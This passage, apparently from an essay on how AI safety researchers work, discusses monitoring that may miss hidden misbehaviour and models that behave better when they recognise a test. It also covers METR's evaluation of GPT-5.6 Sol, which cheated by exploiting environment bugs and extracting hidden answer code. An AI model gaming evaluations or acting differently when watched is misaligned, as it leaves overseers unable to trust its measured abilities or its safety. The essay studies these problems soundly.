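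A drop in alerts, which a product engineer would normally welcome, may mean only that a laboratory is catching a smaller share of incidents. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 incidents with one model and detects only 20 with the next. From the alert log alone, researchers can't tell whether the new model caused 25 incidents, of which the laboratory again caught 80%, or 100, of which it caught only 20%. They can test their monitoring by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it they catch, although planted cases may be easier to spot than those a model has learned to hide. METR says outsiders can't rule out such evasion with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

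The habit of distrusting a good score should therefore carry over to safety research, perhaps more than any other habit. Harmless alerts are likely to be a problem there too, with worse consequences, because a safety team that learned to ignore them might also ignore a warning of a serious problem.

### Models that may recognise a test

The email model from the earlier examples gives the same answer to an email whether it comes from an engineer's test or a customer. When the model's accuracy falls after release, engineers can look for a difference between the test emails and the live ones. A language model, however, may respond to signs of a test in its input, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy opportunity to break a rule. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness"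 in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases that look real and in 1% of cases that look like a test. If 60% of the test cases give themselves away, researchers will measure a rate of

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.6\%$$

This is less than half the rate in real use, even if the test covers exactly the right tasks. More test cases of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

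Safety researchers could benefit from building tests from records of real use, much as product engineers add live failures to their validation data. Those records should contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. Passing a saved set of test cases is useful evidence that an old bug has not returned, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model will behave well after release.

Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI gave METR access to this text. METR credits OpenAI with not training against it, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. The studies of explanation tools described earlier covered plots and highlighted images, so they can't show how well people interpret written reasoning, but they do suggest that people may accept a plausible account too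 easily.

### The work both groups share

These differences may affect only a small part of a safety researcher's day. Safety researchers and engineers who maintain product models both spend a lot of time reading raw data, suspecting bugs and comparing slices. All eight of Owen's participants said engineering and debugging were important and could be very time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails. Another said the hardest bugs cause no error message but give mathematically wrong results. Engineers who maintain product models have the same problem.

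*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) also provides some evidence from a frontier laboratory. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and 55% of them used its model Claude for debugging every day. Records of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, show that the Alignment & Safety team used 7.5% of its sessions to build interfaces, often to display data. This was a larger share than any other team's, which suggests that the team spends time looking at its data.

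Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model makes false statements in 12% of 1,000 test cases, up from 4% for the old model. She splits the results by task and finds that 84 of the 120 false statements come from the 100 cases that require a database lookup. She reads some of these and discovers that the database returned the wrong records, which the model repeated accurately. In the other 900 cases, the model made 36 false statements, which is still 4%. An engineer at a bank could have found this fault the same way, by splitting the results by task and reading some of the failures.

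The objection is convincing for this kind of work. But once the researcher has repaired the database, she still has to decide whether the 36 remaining statements were mistakes or deception, whether 4% is acceptable, and whether she has tested the right situations. Debugging skill may not help her much with those decisions, and the earlier studies contain little evidence about how people make them.

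### One model, three time horizons

METR had to make such a decision when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first estimates the human time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

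$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same software. It published three results, which depend on how it scored those attempts:

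| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper limit of 11,400 hours would be more than five years.

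A few long tasks can have this much influence because the curve is often shallow. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the team discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *β* fixed at 0.6, these rates alone would put the time horizon at about 8, 26 and 66 hours. METR's real estimates use all the tasks, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

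Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes assumes either that it could have solved the tasks honestly or that cheating is part of what METR wants to measure. The second assumption has some merit, since finding hidden source code takes skill and a dangerous model might not follow rules. METR could best measure honest ability by repairing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, but new loopholes might appear. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a new prompt could change the result too.

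METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore didn't believe the model would enable fully automated AI research and development. METR may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is one of the things such a test is supposed to detect. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

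METR wrote down much more of its judgment than most of the scientists interviewed by Liu and colleagues. It defined cheating, gave examples, published all three results and named the other evidence it had relied on. Readers who prefer a different rule can see how it would change the result. The post doesn't give the number of cheating attempts or explain how staff classified borderline cases and weighed the trend against the other scores. An observer at METR's discussions could have recorded those choices as people made them.

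### The nearest substitutes for a proper study

Several projects have studied people at frontier laboratories or people who work on AI safety, but for other purposes. Owen interviewed eight people to learn which parts of AI research machines could take over. Each interview lasted an hour, and one of its two planned parts covered tests for AI systems. Three participants worked at large industry laboratories or had recently done so. Owen recruited people for their experience improving or building models, though one worked on interpretability and another on evaluating models, both of which overlap with safety.

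Six of Owen's participants said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, although their descriptions suggest that this took little dedicated time. If so, an observer who visited for a day might miss the decisions that matter most. One participant said that much of the work involved problems with large computing clusters that a typical paper wouldn't mention. Owen proposes recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time, which could capture the work on clusters but would miss decisions made away from the computer.

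Anthropic's study of its own staff is larger and gets closer to daily work. Besides its August 2025 survey, the company interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Employees kept most tasks that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, though many expected to delegate more as models improved. One engineer avoided delegating some work because Claude lacked their "intrinsic information" about the team's code. Most of that information could probably be written down, but the engineer preferred doing the task to explaining it. The survey and interviews covered engineers and researchers from across the company, so they can't show how safety researchers in particular make decisions.

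The Claude transcripts may be the most promising source for future research, because a researcher who asks Claude to write an experiment may explain what it is for. One employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. An observer in the office would therefore hear fewer conversations between colleagues, and the transcripts would contain more of people's reasoning. Anthropic used the transcripts to study the kinds of coding tasks, their complexity and how much Claude did without help, but not how people choose experiments.

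In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported an exercise in which teams searched a language model for an objective that its trainers had hidden in it. Like the studies that planted faults in a census table or an image model, this exercise had a known answer, so the researchers could tell whether a team had succeeded. It was also much closer to frontier safety work. But participants in such an exercise presumably expect to find something, whereas a safety researcher doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when it is reasonable to stop. A planted objective may also leave different traces from one that develops by accident.

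Other projects examine the research community instead of its experiments. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, analysed online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these hold together a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This could help explain why safety researchers consider some questions important, but not how a researcher decides that an odd result is a bug. Ahmed's research in progress on the "emergent work practices" of people in AI alignment, described in a talk announcement from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), is much closer to what is missing.

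A 2026 sociology paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, analyses how published safety experiments make speculative risks tangible. Published experiments usually leave out failed attempts, as Liu and colleagues found in other sciences. *What is it like doing AI safety work* reports interviews with ten safety researchers about their daily tasks, but the interviewers wanted to help people choose a career, and they warn that the ten were not a random sample. Two other interview studies mainly gathered opinions about the future. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered which research would do most to reduce existential risk, and Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers about AI systems that improve themselves.

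### Confidentiality and self-study

An outsider who watched safety researchers at a frontier laboratory would probably see training methods, unreleased models and weaknesses that attackers could use, so the company has good reasons to control what the outsider publishes. But it could use the same control to remove embarrassing findings, and readers could not easily tell.

For its evaluation, for example, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. According to METR, both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation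 as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice about approval, so the arrangement was not limited to one model.

A company that studies itself has fewer problems with access, but its staff may be less frank. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* collected employees' names, and the company acknowledges that this lack of anonymity may have led people to exaggerate Claude's benefits. About half of the replies came from posts in internal chat channels and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom answered. The company then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic also notes that people with strong opinions about Claude may therefore be overrepresented.

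Microsoft's researchers removed names, and Passi and Jackson used invented ones. Either method would offer less protection at a frontier laboratory, because there are only a few such companies and readers could often identify one from a description of its model or a well-known incident. An employee who admitted to ignoring a warning might also be easy to identify.

Passi worked as both a data scientist and a researcher at the e-commerce company, which suggests one way to get access. A laboratory could also ask its safety researchers to write down, before each major experiment, what they expect to happen and what result would change their minds. It could then give all of these notes to an outside researcher once the model is public and any weaknesses have been fixed. People might word their notes more carefully if they knew a stranger would read them, but they would be writing before they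 knew the result.
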